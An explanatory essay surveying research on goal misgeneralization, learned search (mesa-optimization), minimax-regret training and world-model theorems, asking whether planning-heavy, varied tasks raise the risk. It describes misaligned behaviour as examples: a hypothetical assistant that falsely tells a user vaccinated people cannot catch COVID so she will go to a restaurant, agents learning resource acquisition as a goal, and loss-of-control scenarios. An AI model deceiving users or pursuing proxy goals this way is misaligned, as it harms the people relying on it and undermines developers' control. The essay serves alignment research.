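# Do planning-heavy and highly varied environments make harmful goal misgeneralization more likely?

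## What goal misgeneralization is, and why planning and variety might matter

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. For example, an agent trained to solve mazes can still find its way through unfamiliar ones but goes to the wrong place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes goal misgeneralization as one of two ways a system can come to act against its developers' intentions. A more specific claim is that the risk is greatest where tasks require planning or differ widely from one another.

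Most research on the subject uses reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. An agent, which is a program that acts in an environment, observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

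Training covers only some of the situations an agent will face later. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in training and those afterwards. Once training ends, the reward no longer changes the policy, so behaviour after a shift depends on what the network has already learned.

### The red-door example

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrated the problem with a thought experiment. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The designers' reward function is

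$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

but another function fits the same training record:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The two agree on every run through the training mazes, so more training in those mazes would not separate them. Which one best describes the finished agent depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others.

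In the new mazes, the doors are blue, and there are also red objects that are not doors. The agent may go to the blue door, or it may go just as reliably to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that it may also fail to generalize at all. "Reach a door" is the intended goal, which the designers want and the training reward correctly measures. "Reach something red" is a proxy goal, which earns nearly the same reward in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. Without the red objects, an agent that pursues redness would have nothing to pursue, and an observer could easily mistake it for one that had stopped working.

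Hubinger and colleagues described agents whose networks search over possible actions or plans and score them against an objective represented inside the network. They named this mesa-optimization; a plainer name is learned search. The mistake in the red-door story doesn't require learned search, since a network with only a habit of steering towards red patches would make the same mistake in many mazes. The 2022 definitions of goal misgeneralization dropped the requirement of learned search, so a demonstration of goal misgeneralization is not by itself evidence that the agent plans.

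### Two failures that resemble it

In a capability failure, a system no longer does anything competent when it meets a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show the contrast in a single agent, which another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The correct order changed from episode to episode, and the agent gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by an "expert" bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot.

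Shah and colleagues then tested the agent under two changes. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe its past reward. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so its competence made the result worse.

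In reward misspecification, the reward itself favours behaviour the designers do not want. If the designers of the red-door mazes had mistakenly written $O_{\text{alt}}$ into the program as the reward, an agent that collected red objects would be doing exactly what its reward favoured. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from goal misgeneralization by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. The score is high under misspecification and low under goal misgeneralization. Many authors call misspecification outer misalignment and goal misgeneralization inner misalignment.

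The test requires knowing what the training reward favoured, which can be hard to establish with human feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, and it learned the proxy goal of giving informative answers, which fitted the rest. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training. If they would have preferred this advice, the reward was at fault and the case is not goal misgeneralization. One InstructGPT author guessed that the ratings on such requests were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

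### Two formal definitions

"Pursues a goal" is a loose phrase, since almost any behaviour fits some goal if the goal may be contrived enough. Langosco and colleagues tighten it by comparing two explanations of the same path $\tau$ through an environment. On one explanation the path comes from something that acts to achieve a goal $R$ (they call this an agent). On the other it comes from an unoptimized rule $d$ that turns observations into actions (a device). There are many possible goals and many possible rules, so the comparison uses a weighted average over each family:

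$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone has seen the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. We can then use Bayes' rule to find which goal fits best, since the probability of $R$ given the path is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. In the red-door mazes, a direct route to a red object would raise the probability of "reach something red" and lower that of "reach a door".

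Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A possible goal was to reach one particular square, with all squares equally likely beforehand and some allowance for random slips. A device could see only what kind of cell lay in front of it. They compared four kinds of path:

- In-distribution: the shortest route from a random start to the usual goal square.
- Goal misgeneralization: the goal has moved, and the path still takes the shortest route to the old square.
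- Capability failure: the start has moved, and the path wanders at random unless it happens to cross the one memorized route.
- Robust: the shortest route to the goal, wherever it is.

| Path | −log p(path), goal-directed | −log p(path), unoptimized | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
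| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean better explanations. The odds are about fourteen to one that the wandering path is unoptimized. The misgeneralizing path and the robust path both score 0.9999, so comparing explanations cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a right one. That distinction has to come from the other half of the definition, low reward.

The test is also an easy one, because Langosco and colleagues built the paths by hand to match each description. The result shows that the measure works on clear cases, but not how clearly it would sort trained networks. They acknowledge that sensible prior weights are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments. For the networks they trained, they only named a plausible proxy goal that fitted the behaviour.

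Shah and colleagues define the term without reinforcement learning and without probabilities over goals. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, for example a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, quickly makes it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting,

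1. the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal explicitly. It even covers a language model that was given ten worked examples, each with two unknown variables to ask about. When then prompted to evaluate 6 + 2, the model output a question about the value of 6.

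The first condition is absent from Langosco and colleagues' definition, and it can change whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization. If the red-door agent's camera could not register blue doors, the agent would still travel efficiently to red objects and earn little reward. That would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because no quick tuning would get the agent to the doors. Their definition comes closer to the worry behind the term, that a system could do the right thing but does something else. However, it depends on a notion of "quick" tuning that they call provisional.

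Later work keeps the core idea. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent behaves optimally for the intended goal throughout training, then, in new conditions, behaves optimally for some other goal and does very badly on the intended one. This standard suits proofs better than experiments, where agents are rarely optimal at anything. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the looser 2022 wording and addresses the broader question of whether knowing how an agent was trained makes it possible to predict the goal it will pursue elsewhere. Its experiments cover more than 100 training procedures, with over 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

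### From hard tasks to harm: three links

Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied, branching tasks favour learned search. Langosco and colleagues give a different reason for variety to matter. Without enough of it, reinforcement learning tends to produce memorized sequences of actions that fail under any change, which is a capability failure. Agents need varied training to develop skills robust enough to pursue a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore list sufficiently diverse training as a precondition of goal misgeneralization, alongside a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and diverges from it later. They think that most real-world problems meet both conditions, but stress that the two together do not guarantee the failure.

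The claim that planning-heavy and varied tasks carry the greatest risk assumes that such tasks produce capable planners, that the planners acquire the wrong goal, and that the wrong goal does harm. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Training might produce an excellent planner that heads for doors of any colour. A network that does not plan can still pursue red objects, as the steering habit described earlier would. And an agent that plans its way to a red object in a simulated maze has harmed nobody. Each assumption therefore needs its own evidence, and the overall claim is at most as well supported as the weakest of the three.

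Planning demand is the number of dependent steps ahead that an agent must consider to earn the reward. It is different from the length of the task. A corridor of a hundred squares takes a hundred moves, but every move is the same, so an agent can reach the end by looking one square ahead. A short maze demands more planning if the door is locked, the key is in a side room, and the side room closes permanently once the agent has passed it.

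Tasks like the locked door also create instrumental goals, such as getting the key, which are worth pursuing only because they help to achieve something else. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that yield feedback more often, and intermediate steps often fit that description. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. The need to plan may therefore affect which goal an agent learns as well as how skilled it becomes.

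### Two kinds of variability

"Variability" can mean two things, and one may raise the risk while the other lowers it. Task variety is how much task instances differ in what the agent must do to succeed. Ten thousand mazes with different walls have high task variety because the route that solves one maze fails in the next. But if the goal in every maze is a red door, an agent that learns to seek red things will succeed as often as one that learns to seek doors, however much the walls vary.

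A distinguishing situation, in which pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal, supplies that reason. An example is a maze with a blue door and a red bin in the opposite corner. A designer could repeat this maze throughout training, with almost no task variety, and the agent would never score well by seeking red things. The agent might still learn to go to the door's location rather than to the door itself, since a situation distinguishes only between a particular pair of goals.

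Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the idea exact. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in situation $\theta$ under goal $R$, with later rewards discounted. The regret of the policy is the gap between this and the best attainable value:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

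A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, at a threshold $C$, if some policy optimal for the proxy has regret above $C$ on the intended goal. The distinguishing share, α, is the fraction of training situations that are distinguishing, and β is the same fraction after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worry most about cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one. The red-door story is the extreme case, where α = 0 in training and β = 1 once the doors are blue and red clutter is everywhere.

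α is not tied to task variety. In the best-known experiment, by Langosco and colleagues, computer-generated game levels varied a great deal, but the coin the agent had to collect was always at the far end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it. Bengio and colleagues mention a more diverse training environment as a promising remedy, but whether this helps depends largely on what varies. Adding doors in other colours can affect which goal the agent learns, whereas adding wall layouts may mainly improve its navigation.

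### What counts as harm

Harm in the weak sense is low reward in a test, where the agent does badly at the intended goal, as the sphere-visiting agent did when it followed the anti-expert. Harm in the strong sense is damage to people or property. Experiments in simulated worlds can show only the weak kind, and a large negative score in a game does not correspond to any particular amount of damage outside it.

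Shah and colleagues illustrate the strong sense with a hypothetical assistant that learns to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always meets her friends in restaurants then, and the assistant learns the goal of booking restaurants rather than arranging meetings where she prefers them. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease, and she agrees to go out.

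Bengio and colleagues name three requirements for the gravest outcome, in which people lose control of an AI system and cannot readily regain it: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Goal misgeneralization could create the propensity. People create the opportunity through the access and permissions they give the system, such as letting it run code, open accounts or make payments.

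## Theory: why varied tasks may train agents to search for plans

The argument that varied tasks produce planners comes mainly from Hubinger and colleagues. Only a small fraction of the policies a network could carry out do well in a given environment, so something has to narrow them down. Hubinger and colleagues measure this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies, so ten bits reduce 1,024 candidates to one. They start from the hypothesis that guaranteeing any given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits, arguing that with fewer, the remaining set would still contain policies that fall short.

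The halving can happen during training or while the trained network runs. Training can do it by tuning the network's responses, which leaves the network with heuristics, or rules of thumb. The trained network can also do some of it by comparing possible plans and keeping those that score well, which is learned search. An agent with heuristics might cross a maze by always turning towards open space, whereas an agent with search would trace several routes from its current square before moving.

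An agent has no reason to search on easy tasks such as tic-tac-toe, where a few rules are enough for perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which also favoured heuristics. Varied tasks favour search, because heuristics have to suit every instance the agent may meet, but a search only has to find a good action for the current one and can do so even if that instance is completely new.

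### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model. An environment consists of $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimization in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The trained network supplies a further $x$ bits by searching each time it faces an instance. Building a network that can search that well costs $f(x)$ bits of the training budget, and the remaining $P-f(x)$ bits go into heuristics. No heuristic helps with more than one instance, so each instance gets an equal share, $(P-f(x))/N$. The search applies in full to whichever instance comes up. The amount of search that gives each instance the most optimization is therefore

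$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x, \qquad P-f(x)\ge 0,$$

where arg max means the value of $x$ that makes the expression largest, and the condition keeps the cost of search within the training budget.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify $f$. If, for example, $P=1000$ and $f(x)=x^2$, each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. An extra bit of search then takes about $2x$ bits from heuristics in total and adds one bit to each of the $N$ instances. More search therefore helps until $x=N/2$, unless the budget runs out first.

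| Instances (N) | Bits per instance from heuristics | Bits per instance from search | Total | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.5 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 10 instances, search supplies only 5 of the 102.5 bits. With 50, it supplies 25 of 32.5. With 100, the rule $x=N/2$ would give 50 bits of search, but that would require 2,500 bits and only 1,000 are available. All 1,000 bits therefore go into search, which yields $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$ bits, leaving none for heuristics.

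In this model, as variety grows, search supplies a larger share of the agent's capability, though total capability falls. More training partly reverses this effect. With $P=10{,}000$ and 100 instances, heuristics supply 75 bits and search supplies 50. The balance between them therefore depends on how varied the environment is relative to the amount of training.

### Which assumptions carry the result

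The direction of the effect is the same for any $f$ that does not depend on $N$. Multiplying the expression by $N$ gives $P-f(x)+Nx$, which has its maximum at the same $x$. Increasing $N$ raises this more at high $x$ than at low $x$, so the best $x$ cannot fall.

The particular amounts and the smooth increase both come from the choice of $x^2$. Suppose instead that a network needs 400 bits of machinery before it can search at all, so that $f(x)=400+x^2$ for $x>0$ and $f(0)=0$. The best amount of search is then zero below 40 instances and jumps to 20 bits at that point. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to take such thresholds seriously. Training improves a network through small changes, and a search procedure may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. Training could therefore fail to find search even where search would perform best.

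The assumption that $f$ does not depend on $N$ matters more. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is a general procedure that looks much the same in every environment, though they concede that $f$ won't be completely independent of $N$. But a network that searches also has to predict the results of its actions, and learning to do this may take more training in a more varied world. If $f$ rose in proportion to $N$, for example as $f(x)=Nx^2/10$, the best amount of search would be 5 bits whether there were 10, 50 or 100 instances. More variety would still weaken the heuristics for each instance, but it would no longer increase the amount of search.

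$N$ is hard to count, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. If one rule for backing out of dead ends works in ten thousand mazes with different walls, those mazes don't count as ten thousand instances in the model. The model applies to task variety only to the extent that heuristics don't carry over from one task to the next.

Some experiments bear on the toy model's assumption about cost, although they concern a general method other than planning. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn a new task from examples in their input, without further training. In small transformers, this ability replaces memorization quite suddenly as the number of training tasks grows. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute the switch to the relative speeds at which the two solutions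 develop, rather than to limited capacity for memorizing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that memorization slows as tasks become more diverse, while the general solution takes about as long to form regardless, which is close to what the toy model assumes. It also identifies a second threshold, at a different level of diversity, that probably does reflect limited capacity.

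More training can also strengthen memorization. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers keep moving closer to the memorizing solution over 100,000 training steps, even when the tasks are diverse enough for the general method to prevail. That fits the toy model's behaviour when $P$ grows and $N$ stays fixed. However, inferring a task from examples differs from searching over plans, and a search procedure may be much harder for training to find.

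### Compression, branching games and human modelling

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument does not require much variety. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, and a search procedure can be a compressed version of the policy it produces. Their example is a single long and complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, training on that one maze could produce an agent that solves all mazes. The toy model's result is very different, since the best amount of search is half a bit when $N=1$ and $f(x)=x^2$.

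They expect compression to matter most when the details vary but one strategy works in every case. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but the same kind of look-ahead works in all of them. A network that has to memorize labels for random noise has no such shared structure to use.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption about how strongly training favours short descriptions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that modern deep learning works with a fixed amount of computation and does not strongly favour brevity, so a compact search procedure has little advantage. Search also uses computation and memory that the network could otherwise devote to better heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They expect a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on running time to discourage it, because heuristics worked out in training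 are quicker to use. The running-time penalty matters less for a network that can store intermediate results and return to them. Neither side has a settled account of which programs gradient descent finds in realistic environments.

Branching games are another reason to expect search. A chess move opens up many replies, each of which opens up many more, and heuristics alone struggle to cover them. When Hubinger and colleagues were writing, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues infer that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, assuming reasonable limits on computation. The success of hand-written search is suggestive, but it shows only that search helps. Training would still have to discover a search procedure, and a network with enough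 capacity might play well on heuristics alone.

The last argument is that an agent that has to predict humans may need to reason about optimization, since humans often pursue goals by weighing options, and it could reuse that reasoning to choose its own actions. Hubinger and colleagues extend this to any training data that humans generate, since a model of the writers would help predict what they write. This is the most speculative of the arguments for learned search, because an agent might represent someone else's planning accurately, as a chess commentator does, without using the same process to decide what to do.

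If variety encourages search, developers could try to discourage it by keeping tasks narrow. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many specialized AI services that together offer the abilities of one general system. In the toy model, this amounts to training many networks, each with a small $N$. However, strong compression could produce search even within a narrow task, as in the single-maze example. Narrowing the task could also remove the situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. A service trained only in mazes with red doors might plan less, but its training would do no more than before to make it prefer doors to red things.

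### What competence at multi-step goals requires

The toy model covers variety but not planning demand. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers both. It shows that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

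The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and does not randomize. It receives a goal as part of its input, and the goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then recover the world model with an error of at most

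$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof infers a probability from the agent's choices in a series of bets, so the agent never has to report a belief. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. For its next 100 attempts, the agent can commit to the goal that the door opens at most $k$ times or the goal that it opens more than $k$ times. Its first action reveals which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than 40" when $k$ is 40 and "at most 90" when $k$ is 90. Its choice switches near $k = 70$, and dividing that value by 100 gives the probability that the door opens.

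For a door that opens half the time, an agent with $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$ must encode the probability to within about 0.075. If the agent has only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success ($\delta=0.9$), the permitted error rises to about 0.22, but it falls back to 0.075 at $n=901$. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode the probability accurately if the sequences are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If the door opens once in a thousand attempts, the first agent's permitted error is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know very little about them.

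Richens and colleagues also prove that myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after the first action, can be optimal at all such goals even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from their policies. By this reasoning, an agent need not learn a world model to do a task like the hundred-square corridor, which is long but requires little planning.

Real agents rarely meet a guarantee for every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents became competent at longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends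 the theorem to agents that randomize and to partially observed environments. The proof for randomizing agents requires $\delta$ below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller family of goals is enough.

These results establish that the policy contains the knowledge needed for planning but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also concerns varied goals, whereas the red-door agent has a single goal in many mazes. Richens and Everitt (2024) come closer to that case by showing that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

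### Learned search and the wrong goal

Neither the toy model nor the theorem includes a proxy goal. In the toy model, more search always improves task performance, which assumes that the search scores plans correctly. The agent in the theorem pursues whatever goal it is given, and its knowledge of the world would serve a different goal equally well. At most, then, they support the claim that varied and planning-heavy tasks produce capable planners, and they provide no evidence about whether those planners acquire the wrong goal.

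The same gap affects the claim that search generalizes well. A search is only as good as its list of available actions, its predictions of their results and its scoring of those results. In an unfamiliar maze, an agent that misjudges where its moves will take it may walk into walls, which is a capability failure. An agent that predicts its moves perfectly but scores red objects above doors will reach the red objects efficiently, which is goal misgeneralization. Varied tasks may force an agent to improve its predictions without pushing it to correct its scoring.

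The red-door agent could go wrong without any search, and Langosco and colleagues add that an agent that searches may have the intended goal. Such an agent could still cause trouble by pursuing that goal through unacceptable means. They allow that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization may be the same thing if "mesa-optimization" covers any system whose behaviour looks goal-directed. But under that definition, much of the argument about search would no longer apply, because it depends on what happens inside the network.

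In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained that an internal definition is preferable because two networks can behave identically throughout training, one through search and the other through heuristics, and then generalize differently. He guessed that most systems of the time did not search in the relevant sense. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game *Dota 2* at a roughly professional level, clearly looked like it was trying to win, but he suspected that its play came mostly from heuristics, without an internal representation of a coherent goal. Researchers have since reported signs of planning in some networks not designed to plan.

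Hubinger and colleagues expect an agent that searches to pursue its objective, even a wrong one, more reliably after a distribution shift, because it computes each action from that objective. For example, a red-seeking habit might fail in a maze where the red object is behind a locked door, whereas an agent that searched for routes to red things would find the key. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search always comes with a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

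## Theory: when training cannot tell two goals apart, and what the error costs

An agent that searches needs a goal to search for, and training may give it the wrong one. The two prerequisites that Langosco and colleagues list, varied training and a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal, do not determine which goal the agent learns. The proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training, because the agent could hardly have earned its high reward there by pursuing something unrelated. Beyond that, Langosco and colleagues think the learned goal depends mostly on inductive bias.

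### Why proxies can be easier to learn

The red-door mazes illustrate the two advantages that Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have, simpler features and more frequent feedback. A network can detect red from the colour of a few pixels, but it has to combine edges and shapes to recognize a door. An agent in a large maze might reach the door once in several hundred moves, but it can get closer to something red on almost any move. Langosco and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues with the related observation that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when designers train them on a proxy reward. This shows that proxies can help learning, but not how often networks adopt them unprompted, because the designers choose the proxy deliberately.

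The steps of a longer task can become proxies in the same way. If a key always precedes the reward for opening a door, training reinforces getting the key as well as opening the door. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents that earned reward only for opening chests kept collecting keys they had no use for.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state environment to show that even a slight confusion of this kind can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. The agent waits in a common state, where it receives no reward. From there it can move to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1, and then to a final goal, where the reward is large, before returning to the common state. If the reward at the final goal is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred, a full cycle takes 102 steps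 on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the agent values the instrumental state at +1 instead of −1, which is only a twentieth of the value of the final goal. Under these values, completing the cycle gives 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state gives 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to two properties of the environment. The rewarding states are hard to revisit, and some state that is useful as a step towards them is easy to remain in but has low reward.

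They study misspecified reward, which can arise when a system infers what people want from their choices and mistakes a means for an end, for example by treating eating vegetables as the goal when people do it for their health. In goal misgeneralization the reward is correct, so training in this same environment would penalize an agent for lingering in the instrumental state. The error could survive only if lingering was impossible or harmless in training, for example because that state always led straight to the goal.

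Variety removes some proxies more readily than others. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect training on a wider range of tasks to break many accidental correlations between reward and features of the environment, such as the color of a door. But many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so adding more of them might keep reinforcing resource acquisition as a goal. To separate that proxy from the intended goal, training would need tasks in which gathering more resources earns less reward.

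### When distinguishing situations are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about the distinguishing share α. They assume finite numbers of situations, states and actions, and a policy that can observe which situation it is in. Every situation is either non-distinguishing or distinguishing at the threshold $C$. Since training rarely finds the best policy, they consider every policy within a tolerance ε of it.

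Their theorem on standard training, which maximizes expected reward over a fixed mix of situations, also scales total reward to lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is at least one policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal optimally after deployment and satisfies

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})>\beta C.$$

Here $G^R$ is regret on the intended goal, as before, averaged over the training situations $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ or the deployment situations $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$.

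Suppose that α = 0.005, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and $C$ = 0.8. One training maze in 200 is distinguishing. A policy that seeks red things loses between 0.8 and 1 in that maze and nothing in the other 199, so its average loss in training is at most 0.005, which is within the tolerance ε. After deployment, nine mazes in ten are distinguishing, and the same policy loses on average more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 out of a possible 1.

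More variety can make the two goals harder to tell apart. Suppose a designer has 1,000 training mazes, 50 of which have blue doors and red clutter, so α = 0.05. Adding 9,000 mazes with new wall layouts and red doors would improve the agent's navigation but reduce α to 0.005. An agent that seeks red things would then lose too little reward for training to rule out that goal reliably.

The other theorem concerns minimax expected regret, where training aims to minimize a policy's regret on the mix of situations that is worst for it. A policy able to observe its situation could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε after deployment, whatever α and β are. In the example, the loss falls from more than 0.72 to at most 0.01. A policy that seeks red things has a worst-case regret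 far above zero, because the worst mix for it consists entirely of mazes with blue doors and red clutter.

The guarantee needs more than a change of objective:

- Designers must be able to train the agent in distinguishing situations, though they need not know beforehand which these are.
- The reward must be correct in those situations.
- Something must find the worst mix. If the search for it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
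- If the agent observes its situation only partly, the bound has to allow for regret that no policy could avoid.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, regret-based methods misgeneralized less than standard training but did not always find policies that met the standard.

The theorem on standard training shows that a misgeneralizing policy is possible, but not how likely it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the model. Many other policies fall within the same tolerance. Some seek doors everywhere, and others stand still in every blue-door maze, which also loses at most 0.005 in training. A small α permits both goal misgeneralization and capability failure, so something else must determine which occurs.

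### When no training situation distinguishes the goals

A lemma by Friedl and colleagues covers the extreme case. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. Suppose that, under some other distribution, every policy optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. If the training procedure may output any agent optimal throughout training, it may then output one that pursues the second goal in new conditions.

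For example, an engineer might label computer programs as correct or incorrect and get every label right. An agent trained on those labels might learn to predict whether a program is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer can't reliably label those programs for the training data. Longer programs or more programming languages would make the tasks more varied, but the labels would still fit both goals as long as the engineer could judge every program correctly.

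This lemma does not depend on the tolerance ε, so the problem remains even if training finds an exactly optimal policy. It does assume that training may output *any* optimal agent. That assumption would fail if the biases of a real training procedure reliably favoured predicting correctness. The lemma therefore rules out a guarantee based on good training behaviour alone, but not one based on knowledge of inductive bias, which nobody yet has for large networks.

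### How planning can raise the cost

Planning affects $C$, the size of the loss in a distinguishing situation, although neither Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems nor this lemma mentions planning. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than capability failure because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

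Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions would normally reduce capability failures. But if the scoring is systematically biased, better predictions could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Looking further ahead can also change which actions are worth taking. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step from whatever it is pursuing. It could instead spend two steps, without reward, acquiring a resource that doubles its reward from then on. If it looks $h$ steps ahead, it expects a total reward of $h$ without the resource and $2(h-2)$ with it. Acquiring the resource yields more reward only if $2(h-2)>h$, which means $h>4$.

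| Steps ahead | Reward without the resource | Reward with the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 20 | 36 |

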